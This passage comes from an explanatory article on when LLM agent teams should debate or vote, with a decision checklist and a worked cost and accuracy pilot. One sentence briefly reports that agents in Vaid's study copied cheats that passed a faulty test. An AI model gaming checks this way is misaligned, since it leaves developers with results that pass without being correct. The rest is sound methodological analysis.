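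Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It is reasonable to expect some threshold like this, because a strong agent leaves the team fewer errors to correct. The exact number is doubtful, however. Debate helped slightly on the office tasks, even though a single agent already completed 63% of them. The effect representing diminishing returns was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the fact that results from the same benchmark aren't independent. A different finding, that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better, clearly survived this adjustment.

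Chance can also create an apparent threshold. On two of the benchmarks, each score came from only 20 tasks. If an agent that normally succeeds 45% of the time happens to score 60%, a team will probably score lower even if teamwork has no effect.

The study doesn't test independent voting. In its "independent" teams, a final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or counting votes, so their poor results aren't evidence against voting. Kim and colleagues also report a 17.2-fold "error amplification" in these teams, but that figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. Measured by failed tasks, error rates in teams rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

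A coordinator may suit work that needs dividing, but it is less useful for a short question. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) compared teams that debated and voted with teams whose leader gave instructions and made the final decision. With each of the four small models they used, the voting teams were more accurate on two sets of common-sense questions. They report no significant difference on two sets of social questions, but this contrast is unreliable evidence that the best structure depends on the task. For one of the social sets, their statistical test gives a difference of less than one point, while their published accuracies differ by 7 to 14 points.

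### Debating only when the first answers disagree

A system can also postpone the choice until it has seen some answers. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a method that first checks whether agents agree, and starts a debate between two different models only if they don't. The debate ends when the two agree. It also ends if they keep repeating their original answers or keep swapping answers, since another round would probably change nothing. The system passes unresolved questions to a further stage.

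The savings can be large. As in the earlier example, five agents that always debate for two rounds produce 15 answers per question. If they debate only when their first answers differ, and that happens on 30% of questions, they produce an average of

$$5 + 0.3 \times 10 = 8$$

answers. Reading costs fall too. In a debate where everyone reads everyone else, each round requires five agents to read four messages each, or 20 in total. With ten agents the total is 90. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) avoids this growth by pairing agents, and proves that debating only uncertain questions can improve on a single leading agent while costing less than constant debate. The proof can't establish that debate helps on the uncertain questions of a particular task, which remains something to measure.

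*iMAD* (2025) decides whether to start a debate without waiting for several agents to disagree. It uses a classifier that looks for signs of hesitation in a single agent's answer. On medical exam questions, this method used 62.7% less text than a vote among repeated answers from one model, and its accuracy was 4.7% higher. On general knowledge questions, debating every time did slightly better. Wrong answers often sounded fluent and confident, so the classifier missed some questions that needed a debate.

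Disagreement is also an imperfect signal that debate is needed. Shu's code judges were unanimous on a third of their wrong initial verdicts, so a debate triggered by disagreement would have missed those errors. The problem is worse in a hidden profile, where the facts that all agents share can lead them to the same wrong answer. A developer therefore needs to check whether facts are split among the agents before treating agreement as a reason to skip discussion.

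### Five checks to make in order

The following order puts the checks that need only a reading of the task before those that need scored answers:

| Check | What to do if the answer is yes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a tool check the answer? | Generate several answers and keep one that passes | Mostly inference |
| 2. Do agents hold different facts? | Put all the facts in front of every agent before anyone answers | Direct evidence |
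| 3. Is one agent reliably better? | Follow it, or give its vote more weight | Evidence for the problem, calculation for the remedy |
| 4. Do the agents make the same mistakes? | Use different models of similar skill, or find new evidence | Some evidence for mixing models, inference for new evidence |
| 5. In a pilot, does debate correct more answers than it spoils? | Debate, if the gain is worth the price | Direct measurement |

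If the answer to all five is no, an independent vote is the sensible default, or an average if the answers are numbers.

The case for the first check is mainly common sense. If a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, the models don't need to persuade each other. Few of the experiments compared such a program with discussion, and in Shu's small test it corrected only two verdicts. A faulty program can also do serious harm, as when Vaid's agents copied cheats that passed a bad test. The developer should therefore try the program on some answers already known to be right or wrong.

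The second check has the best support. Groups solved nearly all of the HiddenBench tasks on which researchers tried forced disclosure, and Han's clue cards gave the same result in a different setting. Pooling comes before voting because voting on partial evidence can strengthen the agents' shared misunderstanding.

The third check is based on evidence that mixed panels often score below their best member. Following that member is a good remedy only if its lead is real, and confirming a lead of ten percentage points can take about 100 scored questions. The same questions can also show how often the agents are wrong together, so the fourth check needs no extra ones. Mixing models of similar skill brought modest gains in Chen's tests. It is reasonable to infer that looking for new evidence helps when all the agents share an error, but this hasn't been tested directly against adding more agents.

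The order of the five checks is also an inference, since no experiment has tested them as a sequence. The checks leave out the popular advice to vote on reasoning tasks and seek consensus on knowledge tasks, because most of the difference behind that advice disappeared when Kaesberg and colleagues used a larger model.

### A pilot with invented numbers

In a made-up example, a developer has 100 questions with known answers. Five agents vote at a total cost of $10 and get 60 right. The same agents then debate, which brings the total cost to $40. Debate corrects 9 of the 40 wrong answers and makes 6 of the 60 right ones wrong, so the group ends with 63 right.

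Debate cost $30 more than the vote and got three more answers right, or $10 per extra right answer. That may be worth paying for medical questions but not for sorting customer emails. The developer should also test a vote with 20 voters, which would cost the same $40 as the debate. If the larger vote gets 62 right, debate is only one answer ahead.

The three-answer gain could also be luck. Debate changed the outcome on 15 questions. If it were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one, it would still do at least this well about 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gain at these rates of change, the pilot would need about 1,300 questions. A pilot of 100 can reveal a large benefit or serious damage, but a result this close favours the cheaper procedure.

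The result also depends on how hard the questions are. Let $v$ be the accuracy of the vote, $f$ the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Debate raises accuracy if

$$(1-v)f > vs, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v < \frac{f}{f+s}.$$

Here $f$ is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, and $s$ is 6 out of 60, or 10%, so the limit is about 69%. On an easier set where the vote gets 80 out of 100 right, the same rates would mean 4.5 answers corrected and 8 spoiled. A threshold like the one Kim and colleagues propose is therefore plausible, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same on every task. The pilot questions should be about as hard as the real ones.

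Debate might be worth its price if the group debates only when the vote is split. Suppose the first answers differ on 40 questions, including eight of the nine that debate corrects and five of the six that it spoils. The group again gets 63 right, but the cost falls to $22 because only 40 questions need the extra 30 cents of debate. Each additional right answer costs $4 instead of $10.

A pilot like this needs an answer key. For forecasts, the developer can use past questions, provided the models don't already know the outcomes. For essays, the best available substitute is agreement with several human graders, whose disagreements limit how much the pilot can show. When the developer switches to a new model, both $f$ and $s$ can change, so the old pilot's result may no longer hold.
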